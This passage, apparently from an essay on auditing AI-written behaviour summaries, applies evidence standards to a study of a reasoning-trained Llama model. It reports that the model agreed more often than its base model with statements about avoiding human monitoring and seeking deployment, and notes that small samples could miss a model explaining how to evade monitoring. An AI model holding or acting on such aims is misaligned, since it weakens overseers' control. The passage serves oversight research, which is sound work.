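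### Applying the standard to the reasoning-trained model

The short summary of the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning has three points: staying on task, agency and oversight, and harm avoidance and honesty. The table measures how far someone else could rely on this summary. It does not measure the quality of the research, because Pope and colleagues wrote a research paper, not a safety report.

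| Requirement | What the paper provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable quotations | The full theme table cites numbered hypotheses, which are public, but the paper announces no release of the outputs behind them | Partly |
| Stated sample | The prompt banks, decoding settings and number of outputs that GPT-5 read | Yes |
| Tested themes | Tests of the hypotheses only | No |
| Validated judge | A comparison with two other models, but no human labels for the judge that scored the outputs | Partly |
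| Recurrence | Three runs of the hypotheses, but themes from only one | No |
| Independent repetition | All three runs come from the same team | No |
| Detection limits | A warning that the method may miss rare failures, without a lowest detectable rate | Partly |
| Human reading | Light editing of the theme table's format, with no report of people checking the themes against outputs | No |

The summary is therefore useful as a lead for further investigation, although readers would have to ask for the outputs to check a quotation in context. It doesn't meet the standard for a published comparison, and is much further from the standard for a release decision. Pope and colleagues claim no more than this, describing the pipeline as suited to audits after the fact and as a complement to benchmarks and targeted tests.

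The summary's risk of conflict of interest is low. Neither GPT-5 nor the Qwen judge was given outputs from a model in its own family, and the researchers were either at a university or independent.

The missing requirements matter more for some of the three points than for others. The theme about staying on topic cites 26 hypotheses from all three prompt banks. The themes behind the claims about supervision, harm and honesty cite only hypotheses from the questionnaire-like Persona bank. Six of the eight hypotheses cited for honesty are also among the 11 cited for transparency and oversight, so the second and third points may look like two separate findings even though they share much of their evidence.

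The paper also contains a possible counterexample to the line about supervision. Besides reading full replies, Pope and colleagues measured how likely each model was to agree with the Persona statements, using only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token. The changed model's agreement was 7.7 percentage points higher than the base model's for statements expressing a wish to avoid human monitoring, and 22.6 points higher for statements expressing a wish to be deployed in the real world. The second result fits poorly with the description of an AI without personal goals.

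The full replies suggest something different. According to a condensed version of hypothesis 64, which came from the prompts about monitoring, the changed model treats human monitoring as "context-dependent but generally appropriate". This version had an AUC of 0.79. First-token scores can mislead, and the paper found almost no relationship between them and how well the hypotheses separated the two models. A safety team should still know that one measure moved the other way, and that "generally appropriate" is a weaker position than promoting supervision.

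The sample also limits what the summary can rule out. GPT-5 received only 20 outputs from each model per Persona category, so a behaviour had to occur in at least 14% of a model's replies in a category for the sample to have a 95% chance of including it. If the changed model had explained how to evade monitoring in 5% of its replies in a category, there would have been about a one in three chance that the sample included no examples.

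A more careful version of the line might read as follows:

In one run, GPT-5 reported that the reasoning-trained model was more favourable to human oversight than the base model when asked whether it would make certain statements. Nobody has tested this theme separately, but on a yes-or-no measure, the reasoning-trained model agreed with statements against monitoring slightly more often than the base model did.

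The new version is less quotable, but the safety team can use it to decide what to do next. They could start by having people label both models' replies to the statements about monitoring.

### Costs

The automated part of this work is cheap. Pope and colleagues spent an average of 7.7 cents in model fees on each hypothesis about the reasoning-trained model. Their token counts and prices imply that about 1 cent of this paid for the judge's 120 scores. Nearly all the rest went to GPT-5.

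Testing the themes would therefore cost very little. At the same prices, 400 scores cost about three cents. If an auditor split the 19 themes about the reasoning-trained model into 57 single claims and scored 400 outputs for each, the fees would be under $2. These figures leave out the computing needed to generate the outputs, and a judge that reads long agent transcripts would cost much more. Even so, expense is a weak reason for a developer to publish untested themes.

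The main constraint on checking a summary is people's time. The full version of the line about supervision contains seven claims. If two people each labelled 200 short replies for every claim, they would need to make 2,800 labels, which would take about 47 hours at one minute per label. Rare behaviours and long transcripts would take longer. This is a good reason to require people to read the evidence only for claims that could affect a decision, and to treat the rest of the summary as leads.

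### Confidential transcripts

Developers can't always publish the evidence for a summary, because transcripts may contain users' private conversations, details of a security flaw, or tests that would become useless if a future model trained on them. Confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold the outputs behind the reasoning-trained summary, which came from public prompts and two downloadable models and contain no users' private information.

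When the transcripts are too sensitive to publish, the developer can give them to an outside assessor and publish the counts, the definitions and a few invented examples, labelled as invented. The assessor can confirm that the quotations are accurate and that the sample is what the developer claims. The statement on redactions by Jurkovic and colleagues is a useful model. It covers what Anthropic was allowed to do, what it did, and whether any conclusion changed. A similar statement published with a thematic summary would let readers know whether the developer had removed a theme.

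### Meeting the requirements in form only

A developer could satisfy every row of the table without learning much. Ten runs with the same prompts and the same analyst model would count as recurrence, even if that model made the same mistake each time. Human readers could spend 20 seconds on each transcript. An outside team could use its own prompts but choose easy ones. Braun and Clarke's warning against using reporting guidelines unthinkingly applies here.

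Publishing numbers helps, because "two people read 200 transcripts for 15 minutes each" is harder to fake than "we conducted human review". Surprise checks help more. An assessor could pick quotations at random from the summary, without telling the developer in advance which ones, and trace each back to its transcript. If 5% of a long summary's quotations are wrong or misleading, checking 20 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 60 gives a 95% chance.
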